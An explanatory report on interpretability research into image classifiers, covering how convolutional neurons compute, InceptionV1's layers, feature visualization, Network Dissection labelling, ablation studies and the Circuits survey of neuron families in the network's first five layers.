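# From neurons to circuits: studying the weights and algorithms inside vision models

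## Neurons, activations and weights in an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label for it, such as "tabby cat" or "fireboat". The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic are called weights. Training on labelled examples adjusts the weights in small steps until the network labels images correctly more often, without a programmer specifying how to recognise a cat. The result is a very large set of numbers that works, although nobody can explain why.

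Much of the interpretability research on vision models has studied single neurons, the small detectors that make up a network, and what makes each one respond. In 2018 Chris Olah began trying to explain neurons by the weights that feed into them. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed doing this systematically by looking for circuits, small groups of connected neurons that together carry out a recognisable piece of computation. Most of the early results concern one network, InceptionV1.

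### What one neuron computes

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes the basic operation. A small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that responds to an edge in one corner responds to the same edge anywhere else.

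Take a greyscale image with brightness running from 0 (black) to 9 (white), and one 3×3 patch of it:

```
patch           filter
1  1  8         -1  0  1
1  2  9         -1  0  1
0  1  8         -1  0  1
```

The left column contributes −2, the middle column 0 and the right column 25, for a sum of 23. The network then adds the bias, a fixed number that training also sets. If the bias is −5, the result is 18. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) then turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the neuron's activation at that position is 18. If the patch is flipped left to right, the sum is −23, the bias lowers it to −28, and the ReLU outputs 0. An even grey patch also gives 0. This neuron therefore responds to vertical edges that are dark on the left and light on the right. Bright pixels excite it where its weights are positive and inhibit it where they are negative.

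Colour images have three channels (red, green and blue), so the filter needs a separate grid of weights for each, and the network adds the three sums together. A layer also has many filters, and each one produces its own grid of activations. Those grids are the channels that the next layer takes as input. In this report a neuron means one such channel: a single detector, applied at every position. In general:

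```
activation(x, y) = ReLU( bias + Σ weight(i, j, c) × input(x+i, y+j, c) )
```

Here i and j run over the width and height of the filter, and c runs over the input channels.

The weights into one neuron thus form an array of width × height × input channels. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explain how this shape has influenced which weights researchers study. In InceptionV1's first layer the array is 7×7×3, or 147 numbers. A tiny colour picture has the same format, so the weights can be displayed as one, showing a stripe or a blob of colour. Two layers later, the array is 3×3×64, or 576 numbers. This can't be displayed the same way, because a screen has only three primary colours and the 64 inputs are activations of earlier neurons rather than colours. A weight of 0.4 in such an array gives the strength of a link between two neurons whose roles have not yet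 been identified. Voss and colleagues observe that pictures of first-layer weights are common in the literature, while attempts to look at later ones are rare.

### InceptionV1 and its layers

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which was built for that year's ImageNet challenge. The task was to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. About a hundred of the categories are kinds of dog, which partly explains what many of the network's neurons detect. An answer counted as wrong only if the correct label was not among the network's five best guesses. By that measure, a single copy of the network was wrong on 10.07% of images. An ensemble of several copies was wrong on 6.67% and won the classification contest.

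Far stronger classifiers than InceptionV1 now exist, but circuits researchers chose it partly for its size. According to Distill, the online journal that published their articles, it has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to study one by one.

The network takes a 224×224-pixel image as input. Its first three layers, conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2, have 64, 64 and 192 neurons. Nine "mixed" layers follow, named mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b. Each of these runs filters of several sizes side by side and stacks the results. A label such as mixed3b:379 gives the layer and the number of the neuron within it. Each of the 480 neurons in mixed3b produces a 28×28 grid of activations, or 784 numbers per image.

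In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues mapped common combinations of activations across the layers. At mixed3b they found mostly textures and simple patterns. Around mixed4c they could recognise eyes, leaves and water, and by mixed5b the combinations matched the output categories fairly closely. Sand and water were separate at mixed4c but had merged by mixed5b into something close to "sandbar".

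### Two ways to guess what a neuron detects

Researchers usually start from dataset examples, which are real images sorted by how strongly they activate a neuron. After running a large collection through the network and recording the activations, they look at the top of the list, and preferably at the middle and bottom too. Dataset examples only show correlations, so if every photograph that activates a neuron shows a dog on a lawn, researchers cannot tell from the photographs whether the fur, the ears or the grass is responsible.

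Feature visualization instead builds an image from random noise. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) calculate which small change to each pixel would raise the neuron's activation, apply all those changes at once, and repeat the step 2,560 times. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it raised the neuron's activation, so the method separates what causes the neuron to fire from what merely accompanies those causes.

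Without further constraints, though, the procedure produces an image full of fine, meaningless noise to which the neuron responds strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert counter this by randomly shifting, rescaling and rotating the image a little before each step, which favours patterns that still excite the neuron after these changes. They also optimize a representation of the image in which fine detail forms more slowly. Both measures are the researcher's choices, and they limit a feature visualization to showing what excites a neuron among roughly natural images.

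Feature visualization also tends to return one extreme example, even when a neuron may respond to several kinds of thing. The visualization of mixed4a:143 had two eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images together, penalizing similarity between them, and some had no eyes, so fur texture seemed a better guess. The dataset examples supported this, including a spoon with roughly the texture and colour of dog fur. Some neurons have no single explanation. For example, mixed4e:55 is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, in this case cats, foxes and cars.

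### What a neuron did, and how it does it

Both techniques show only a neuron's activations on the images somebody tried, whether those came from a dataset or an optimizer. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that their maps, made from one million ImageNet images, can show only the activations that occur among such images.

Weights, by contrast, show how the network computes the response. After trying the edge neuron from the worked example on a thousand photographs, a researcher would reasonably call it a detector of vertical edges. Its nine weights and its bias also show how it responds to patches that may never have appeared in those photographs. For example, a single white pixel in the upper right corner of a black patch contributes 9 and the bias subtracts 5, so the neuron fires weakly at 4. The weights also add up to zero, so the researcher can tell without testing that no evenly lit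 patch will excite the neuron at any brightness.

The weights of a neuron deeper in the network are harder to interpret, because they connect it to other neurons and become informative only once somebody has worked out what those neurons detect. Interpreting weights therefore depends on studying activations, and a mistake about what an input neuron detects carries over into the account of everything built from it.

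### The three claims of "Zoom In"

Olah and colleagues, six researchers then at OpenAI, published "Zoom In" in March 2020. They modelled its three central claims on the three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third turned out badly wrong. Olah and colleagues called their own claims speculative, and argued that a strong version of an idea is worth stating even if it may prove false.

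The claim about features is that they are the basic units of a neural network and that people can rigorously study and understand them. A feature here corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, and often to a single neuron. A feature counts as meaningful if it genuinely responds, even if noisily, to a property of the input that a person can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear.

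Olah and colleagues claim that weights connect features into circuits, which people can understand as rigorously as the features themselves. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer, followed by a ReLU, so someone who knows what the neurons in both layers detect should be able to make sense of the weights between them. Circuits are often small, with fewer than a dozen features. Olah and colleagues stress that statements about circuits are falsifiable, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

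The remaining claim, universality, holds that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. Olah and colleagues described their evidence for this as anecdotal. They had seen a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, recur in several network designs and in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. If universality is false, circuits research could continue, but its results would not carry over from one network to the next. Researchers would have to pick a few important models and hope, as Olah and colleagues put it, that these "stop changing every year".

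### Shapes, textures and patterns people cannot see

The features claim addressed an existing dispute. Textbook accounts of deep learning describe a hierarchy in which edges combine into parts and parts into objects. By 2020 several experiments had cast doubt on this account, and Olah and colleagues wrote that the field was divided over whether meaningful features exist.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) ran the best known of these in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional networks). They used style transfer, which redraws one image with the textures of another, to make 1,280 pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and four networks then sorted the pictures into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people followed the shape 95.9% of the time. InceptionV1 followed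 the texture 68.8% of the time, and the other three networks ranged from 57.1% to 82.8%. This preference for texture was not built into the architecture. When Geirhos and colleagues trained one of the networks, ResNet-50, on images whose textures they had replaced with those of random paintings, its share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%.

A network can classify most ImageNet images using only local detail. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that detects which small features occur in patches of 33×33 pixels and ignores how the patches are arranged. Its top five predictions included the right label for 87.6% of images. This result doesn't show whether networks without that restriction use the same strategy.

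Neither result contradicts the features claim as Olah and colleagues defined it. A neuron that detects elephant skin responds to a property people can name, so it is a meaningful feature, though a less impressive one than an elephant detector. Olah and colleagues complained that researchers lacked clear language to distinguish "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" from "an object detector", and that this obscured much of the disagreement.

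Work on adversarial examples poses a more direct threat. These are images altered so slightly that people barely notice, but a network changes its answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced them to patterns that predict the label well but are brittle and incomprehensible to humans. In one test, they took images altered to fool a network, labelled them with the wrong answer the alteration aimed for, and trained a new network on them. The labels made no sense to people, yet the new network could classify ordinary images. If much of a classifier's accuracy comes from such patterns, a catalogue of curves, fur and wheels omits a good part of what it does.

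Later work has weakened both arguments without refuting either. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples do not exploit predictive patterns in the data and look more like blind spots of one set of weights. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues found several faults in the cue-conflict test. The repainted images had texture on the background as well as the object, which strengthened the texture cue, and the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes.

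Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the tiles, which breaks up the overall outline. With a 6×6 grid, which also destroys local contours and parts, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Shuffled images look unlike anything in the training data, so some of that drop may come from unfamiliarity. Even so, the result suggests that these networks depend heavily on contours and object parts, the scale at which curve detectors work.

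Geirhos et al. and Burgert et al. drew their conclusions from the labels that networks gave to altered images. Olah et al. instead spent thousands of hours examining individual neurons and concluded that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction in the space of neuron activations, is understandable.

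## Labelling single units and switching them off

Before the circuits work, researchers had two main procedures for studying single neurons, called "units" in most of these studies. The first labels a unit, for example as "airplane", by comparing its activations with images in which people have marked what is where. The second, ablation, switches the unit off and measures how much accuracy the network loses. From 2013 to 2020, researchers using these procedures disagreed about whether single units matter at all. Much of the disagreement came from differences in what the experiments measured.

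### How Network Dissection labels a unit

Naming what a unit's top images have in common takes a person's time, and two people may choose different names. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced this judgement with a measurement. They first assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including colours, materials, textures, object parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so a pixel on the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

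The procedure for one unit has five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset. This is the unit's threshold.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of its image and mark the pixels that reach the threshold.
4. For every concept, compare the marked pixels with the pixels that carry the concept's label, and compute the overlap score below.
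5. Label the unit with the highest-scoring concept, provided that the score is above 0.04.

```
IoU (intersection over union) =
    pixels that are marked AND show the concept
    / pixels that are marked OR show the concept
```

Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 3,000, and the two areas overlap by 400. The score is 400 / 3,600, or 0.11. With the same areas, an overlap of 154 pixels would be enough for the label "dog", even though 85% of the marked pixels would lie on something else. The strict threshold also keeps the marked area too small for a perfect score. Even if all 1,000 marked pixels fell on dogs, the unit would score only 0.33.

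The threshold also affects which label fits a unit best. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, describes one unit that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses. With a looser threshold, the best label for both is "brown".

To check the labels, the researchers used a version of AlexNet, a 2012 classifier with five convolutional layers, that was trained to recognise scenes. People described its units based on each unit's top images, and raters judged whether each description was valid. For units with valid descriptions, raters then judged the automatic label.

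| Layer | Units | Units with a valid human description | Share of those whose automatic label raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 (59%) | 37% |
| conv2 | 256 | 126 (49%) | 56% |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 (64%) | 54% |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 (67%) | 59% |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 (76%) | 71% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of all units that have an automatic label people found apt. This share is about a fifth in the first layer and slightly over half in the last. Part of the shortfall arises because the method can't report concepts missing from Broden's vocabulary, such as the corner of a room. Its label may also differ from the word a person would choose. Raters called one conv4 unit a window detector, while the method labelled it "chequered". Hand labels for InceptionV1's mixed3b layer also disagree with the automatic ones.

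Still, the labels showed some of what networks learn in training. Of the 194 interpretable units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, 114 detected objects, although the training labels named only scenes. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs developed almost no colour detectors. Deeper architectures had units for a larger number of distinct concepts, ranking from ResNet down through DenseNet, VGG and GoogLeNet to AlexNet, though this count favours networks with more units. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used a different measure, testing how easily people could interpret units, and found no newer design whose units were easier to interpret than GoogLeNet's.

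### Are units better than random directions?

Labelling units makes sense only if units are a good place to look for concepts. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave a reason to doubt this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They collected the images that gave the highest values along random directions in a layer, and did the same for single units. In a digit classifier and in AlexNet, the images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit. They concluded that meaning lies in the layer's whole space of activations, and that individual units have no special status.

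Network Dissection made it possible to test this claim with numbers. Bau and colleagues took the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and applied a random rotation, which replaces every unit with a mixture of all of them. No information is lost, because the next layer can undo the rotation:

```
original network:   g( f(x) )
rotated network:    g'( Q f(x) ),   where g'(r) = g( Qᵀ r )
```

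Here f is the network up to the chosen layer, g is the rest and Q is the rotation. The original and rotated networks give the same answer for every image. But the rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts than the original, when it should have matched about as many if units had no special status.

An example from Zhou and colleagues helps explain the earlier impression. After a rotation, one direction looked like a good head detector because its top images consistently showed heads. Over the entire dataset, however, it overlapped with heads less than the original unit did. Szegedy et al. had looked only at top images, which can make a weak detector look convincing.

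The rotation also provides a baseline for chance matches. Network Dissection tries more than a thousand concepts on each unit and keeps the best, so some will fit by luck. The rotated layer still matched about a fifth as many distinct concepts as the original, which suggests that a label from this method is fairly weak evidence on its own.

Units are easier to interpret than random directions, but they aren't necessarily the best directions available. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) grouped similar activation patterns in a network trained on small images of ten classes, and took the centre of each group as a direction. They scored each direction by how closely its top images resembled one another, and these directions scored higher on average than the units. They measured resemblance with another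 network, which matched human choices only moderately, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Researchers have since broadened the term "unit". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses it for any single number computed from the input, which includes directions and the features of sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

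### The dispute over selective units

A unit can have a clear label and still make no difference to the network's answers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this for units that respond mainly to one class of image. They defined selectivity as

```
selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)
```

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its mean over all the other classes. Means of 6 and 2 give a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that fires for only one class scores 1.

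Morcos and colleagues then set each unit's activation to zero and measured how much the network's overall performance fell. In a small digit classifier, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage (rank correlation of 0.095). In a convolutional network trained on ten classes of small images, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. They also found no sign that selective units mattered more in a 50-layer ImageNet network. They concluded that trying to understand networks through highly selective units, or images optimized for single units, might be misleading.

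The conclusion is broader than what was measured. Morcos and colleagues tested selectivity for classes, not features, as they acknowledge. A curve detector fires on bowls, wheels and snakes, so it would have low class selectivity even if it responded to nothing but curves.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, questioned the other half of the comparison, the damage to overall accuracy. In an AlexNet that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene, they switched off a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points on one class in 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so it barely shows in the overall figure. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, switching off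 that unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

Searching 365 classes for the worst-hit one will find some damage by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions, and found that their effects were less concentrated on particular classes. They also trained a simple program to predict which class would suffer most, using only a unit's overlap scores with the Broden concepts. On units from two networks that were not used in its training, it predicted the right class 38.7% of the time. This is far above chance and links the labels to what the units do, though the prediction fails for most units.

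Both groups agreed that a unit's class selectivity is a poor predictor of how much overall accuracy drops when the unit is switched off. Zhou and colleagues added that it does predict the drop in accuracy on individual classes.

### Removing the units behind "ski resort"

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended the class-by-class approach to groups of units. They used VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, again trained on 365 kinds of scene. For each class, they removed the 512 units of the last convolutional layer one at a time and ranked them by the resulting loss. They then removed the top-ranked units together and tested how well the network could tell the class from all others on new images. Guessing would score 50%.

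| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| none | 81.4% |
| the 4 most important | 64.0% |
| the 20 most important | 53.5% |
| the other 492 | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 units most important for ski resorts left the network barely able to recognise them, but its accuracy across all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Across classes, removing each class's own top 20 units left an average accuracy of 53.0% on that class, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by an average of 3.6 points.

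The top four units for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, which is informative because the units were chosen without using their labels. The same units also helped to explain why the network labelled an adversarially altered photograph of a ski resort "bedroom". Those four detectors responded less to the altered photograph than to the original, while detectors for beds, heads and sofas responded more, in places where the image contained none of these objects.

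### What an ablation can show

A unit may still be doing something even if removing it does little harm. *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (2018) attributes the Morcos result to redundancy, meaning that many other units in the same layer can supply what the missing one represented. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, spreads information more widely, and Zhou et al. found that removing a single unit then did much less damage to any one class.

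An ablation also can't show whether a network needed selective units in the first place, since the remaining weights were learned with the unit present. To address that question, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the training objective that penalized or rewarded class selectivity. Penalizing it raised one network's test accuracy by over 2%. In another network, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

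This is good evidence that networks can work without class-selective units, but the bed and ski-resort experiments indicate that an ordinary network does use the ones it has. For someone trying to explain a particular trained network, the ablation results are more relevant.

In a second paper that year, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argue that attractive pictures of single units had encouraged researchers to assume, without testing, that the picture represents the unit's behaviour, that the unit has a distinct job, and that the unit is typical of the network. They call for falsifiable hypotheses instead, and illustrate this with a series of increasingly strong ones. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is too vague to refute. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable, but confirming it would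 reveal little about whether they matter. A better hypothesis is that ablating them will lower accuracy.

In their strongest version, if the network relies on single curve neurons, removing them should harm the recognition of round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If it relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a direction that represents curves should do more harm than removing single neurons. Leavitt and Morcos include "Zoom In" among the works that made claims from visualization or qualitative properties alone, although Olah et al. had proposed their own test, predicting the effect of editing a circuit's weights.

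The criticism is still current. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that causal and mechanistic studies come closer to the standard, with weakly to moderately falsifiable hypotheses. It also argues that these studies often lack a stable unit to intervene on, or that their interventions lack predictable effects. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares the field's problems to psychology's replication crisis, which led psychologists to register hypotheses in advance and to correct for the number of comparisons they made. That correction is relevant to any method that selects the best of a thousand labels.

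### Labels with AND, OR and NOT

One word is often a poor description of a unit. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) allowed labels to combine Broden concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many formulas to try, so their program starts with single concepts and keeps the ten with the highest overlap scores. It extends each of these with another concept, keeps the best ten again, and repeats until the formulas reach a chosen length.

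They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 scene classifier. Network Dissection had labelled unit 106 "bullring". The longer formula included pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excluded football fields, and the score rose from 0.05 to 0.17. Another unit's formula was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Across all units, the average score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. Some increase was to be expected, because a longer formula can always fit at least as well as a shorter one. Even the higher average leaves most of the units' behaviour unexplained.

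Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, even when the words in the label seemed unrelated. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. The other 31% were polysemantic.

Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to predict errors. The layer feeds directly into the class scores, so the weight between a unit and a class shows how much the unit supports that answer. The unit for water that isn't blue strongly supported "swimming hole". When they coloured the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue, the answer changed to "grotto", and it changed in several other networks too. A unit that supported "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a corridor produced the answer "clean room", though only in the network they had examined. They chose these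 examples as illustrations and give no overall success rate, but using an explanation to construct a mistake in advance is a harder test of it than a high overlap score.

Later work has addressed some of the method's limits. The original formulas describe only a unit's highest activations, so *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) extends the search to lower ranges. The original search can also miss the best formula, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) introduces one that is certain to find it. The method still needs images with labelled regions, as *CoSy* (2024) notes.

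### The computation on either side of a unit

In the VGG-16 network, unit 150 of the last convolutional layer detects airplanes. Bau and colleagues found that a simple threshold on its activation separates ImageNet's airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Ablating the unit can also show which kinds of scene the network recognises less well without it. Neither result shows how the unit detects an airplane. It might combine detectors for wings, tails and engines, or depend partly on a background of sky. The answer is in the 4,608 weights (a 3×3×512 array) that connect the unit to the previous layer, which neither method examines.

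A unit's effect also depends on the layers after it. Bau and colleagues studied a network that generates pictures of churches, in which 20 units were associated with doors. Forcing these units on at a chosen spot usually added a door if the spot was on a building, but did almost nothing in the sky or on a tree. Later layers evidently combine the door signal with information about its surroundings, but the experiment doesn't identify the weights responsible.

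Mu and Andreas could use weights to explain a model's answer because they worked on the last hidden layer, where every connection leads to a named class. One question they left open was how concepts form and combine between the intermediate layers, and they referred readers to "Zoom In" for that.

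## A survey of the first 1,056 neurons of InceptionV1

Researchers need to know what the neurons in each layer detect before they can follow how concepts form from one layer to the next. In "Zoom In", Olah and colleagues promised broad overviews of the features they understood, alongside close studies of a few. Later in 2020 the same six researchers published an overview of InceptionV1's first five layers and sorted all 1,056 neurons in them into families. A family is a group of neurons in one layer that detect variants of the same thing, such as one pattern at a dozen angles or in several colours.

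The project began because Olah wanted to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in the network. The early layers were the easiest place to start because they have fewer neurons and are close to the input, so their circuits are only a few layers deep. For each neuron, the team looked at feature visualizations, dataset examples, and the weights connecting it to the previous and next layers. The team's hand labels therefore draw on more kinds of evidence than Network Dissection, which uses only a neuron's activations, but they also depend on the team's judgement.

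The team compared its work to the periodic table, which Dmitri Mendeleev arranged before anyone had a theory to explain the arrangement.

| Layer | Neurons | Some of the families |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor filters, colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 64 | complex Gabors, colour contrast, low-frequency patterns |
| conv2d2 | 192 | lines, tiny curves, corners, textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | curves, black and white, small circles, triangles |
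| mixed3b | 480 | object boundaries, curved shapes, fur, early heads |

### Edges and colours

Two families make up 85% of the 64 neurons in conv2d0, according to *Distill*, a summary of the survey in the newsletter Dynamically Typed. One family consists of Gabor filters, whose weights form soft stripes of positive and negative values, so each neuron responds to edges at a particular angle. Neurons in the other family respond to colour contrast, for example where blue meets yellow. About ten neurons belong to neither family.

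The team had found mostly these two kinds of neuron in the first layer of every vision model it had examined. InceptionV1's versions are messier than most. The network predates several techniques that make deep networks easier to train, so the researchers guessed that the training signal had reached its early layers only weakly, but they couldn't check this.

Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. The 3×3 edge filter worked through earlier, which gave a weighted sum of 23 for one patch and −23 for its mirror image, shows why this is useful. A filter with every sign reversed gives −23 and 23 instead. If a neuron in the next layer adds the activations of both filters, and biases are left out, it gets 23 from either patch:

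```
s = weighted sum of the original filter
ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s) = |s|
```

Neurons in conv2d1 called complex Gabors work this way, responding to an edge whichever side is brighter. They also take input from several Gabor filters at similar angles, which makes them less sensitive to the edge's exact position. Neuroscientists had long known of animal cells with similar properties, which they call complex cells. The arrangement is easy to see in the weights because conv2d1's filters are 1×1, so a single number connects each pair of neurons.

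The team calls this pattern a "union over cases". Separate neurons detect each case, and a later neuron responds to any of them.

### Lines and the beginnings of shape

The filters in conv2d2 are 3×3, so a neuron there can respond to a particular spatial arrangement of edges. About a quarter of the layer's 192 neurons detect lines, responding more strongly to one longer line than to the striped pattern of a Gabor filter. Others detect tiny curves, corners or lines that spread apart, and one detects a very small circle. The layer also contains many texture and colour detectors, including "centre-surround" neurons, which compare the colour in the middle of a region with the colour around it.

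The feature visualizations of these curve detectors show short straight segments joined end to end, which fits the idea that the neurons are built from Gabor filters. The shape detectors also fire moderately for incomplete versions of their shape. A neuron labelled a line detector may respond to a small curve that follows part of the line, so the label describes only what excites the neuron most.

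### A neuron that computes NOT

In mixed3a, neurons appear that respond to the absence of colour. Earlier colour-contrast neurons compare one colour with its near opposite, whereas many from this layer onwards compare a colour with no colour at all. The survey's example is a black-and-white detector whose large weights are almost all negative and come from neurons that detect colours. The team summarises the computation roughly as

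```
NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR colour 3 OR ...)
```

A small example with invented numbers shows how weights can implement this. Suppose that the neuron has a bias of 3 and receives input from detectors for red, yellow and blue, each with a weight of −1:

```
activation = ReLU( 3 − red − yellow − blue )
```

| Red | Yellow | Blue | Before the ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
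| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | −5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron fires when no colour is present. One strong colour silences it, and adding a second makes no further difference, as in a logical OR. The formula is an approximation for faint colours, since a little red only weakens the response, while a little of all three colours together stops it.

Reading the weights helps here because dataset examples could easily mislead. A detector like this might respond most to old portraits, fog and stone walls, and someone who saw only those photographs might look for an object or texture they share. The negative weights from colour detectors suggest a simpler explanation, that the neuron responds to the absence of colour. This could help the network classify images, since greyscale photographs may be more common in some ImageNet categories. A neuron in a later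 layer detects black-and-white portraits.

Other mixed3a neurons detect shapes. Small-circle and eye detectors combine the tiny curves of conv2d2 with its primitive circle detector, and triangle detectors combine lines at different positions. But the pattern that excites a neuron most can be a poor guide to its role in the network. Judging by the outgoing weights, later neurons often seem to use the triangle detectors simply to detect several edges at once, or combine them with many others to find the outlines of convex objects.

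### Boundaries and fur

The 480 neurons of mixed3b make up 45% of the survey, and they are the hardest to sort. Some still compare the colour in the middle of a region with the colour around it. Others detect circles, spirals, S-shapes or the beginnings of an animal's head.

The boundary detectors combine several signs that one object ends and another begins, such as a change of colour or a change from fine detail to a smooth surface. Their incoming weights show this, whereas in feature visualizations and dataset examples they look like more edge or curve detectors. The input about changes in detail comes from mixed3a's high-low frequency detectors, of which *High-Low Frequency Detectors* counts fifteen. The boundary detectors respond to a change in either direction, so they would fire whether the detailed side was on the left or the right.

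This may also explain why the high-low frequency detectors exist. Training tends to produce a feature only if later layers can use it, and the team suggests that these detectors formed because later layers use them to detect boundaries.

Fur detectors are more specialised. Mixed3a contains neurons that detect patches of fur running in a particular direction. Some neurons in mixed3b combine these so that the directions converge, and respond to fur that parts like the hair on a person's head. The team thinks this circuit may exist because ImageNet contains many images of dogs.

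Dynamically Typed counts over a dozen categories in mixed3b, but many neurons fit none of them neatly. Some appear to partly detect an animal's body part while still responding to many other things. They are too complicated to describe as a simple pattern but not specific enough to name after an object.

### How far to trust the families

The team suspected that some of its families were real groupings, but it called many others categories of convenience or had little confidence in them. It also studied some neurons far more closely than others. Many got only a few minutes of attention, while some later became the subject of whole articles. The team ends the survey by asking whether the families reflect real clusters of features or a taxonomy that is useful to people but somewhat arbitrary.

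Comparing the hand labels with Network Dissection's automatic ones doesn't settle which are right. In mixed3b, many neurons that looked to the team like detectors of curves, boundaries or eyes only weakly matched their automatic labels, which were for something else. Often the label named an object that a layer this early seems unlikely to recognise. For example, Network Dissection labelled neuron 372 "cat", but the team thought it detected whiskers pointing left.

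The automatic procedure could produce this mismatch even if the team was right. The pixels around a cat's whiskers are labeled "cat", so a whisker detector's activations would overlap with that label. If the vocabulary has no entry for whiskers, "cat" may be the best label available.

That makes the whisker label plausible but doesn't show that it is correct. The two labels imply different responses to some images. Mirroring a photograph of a cat in profile reverses the direction of the whiskers, but the image still shows a cat, so the response should drop sharply if the whisker label is correct and change little if the neuron detects cats in general. Whiskers on a seal would provide another test. The survey presents its label as an interpretation and doesn't include measurements of this kind.

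### Three meanings of "how much is understood"

A statement such as "we understand most of these neurons" could refer to any of three quantities:

- Coverage is the share of neurons that somebody has given a meaningful label.
- Fit is the share of one neuron's activity that its label accounts for.
- Explained behaviour is the share of what the whole network does that people can account for from its parts.

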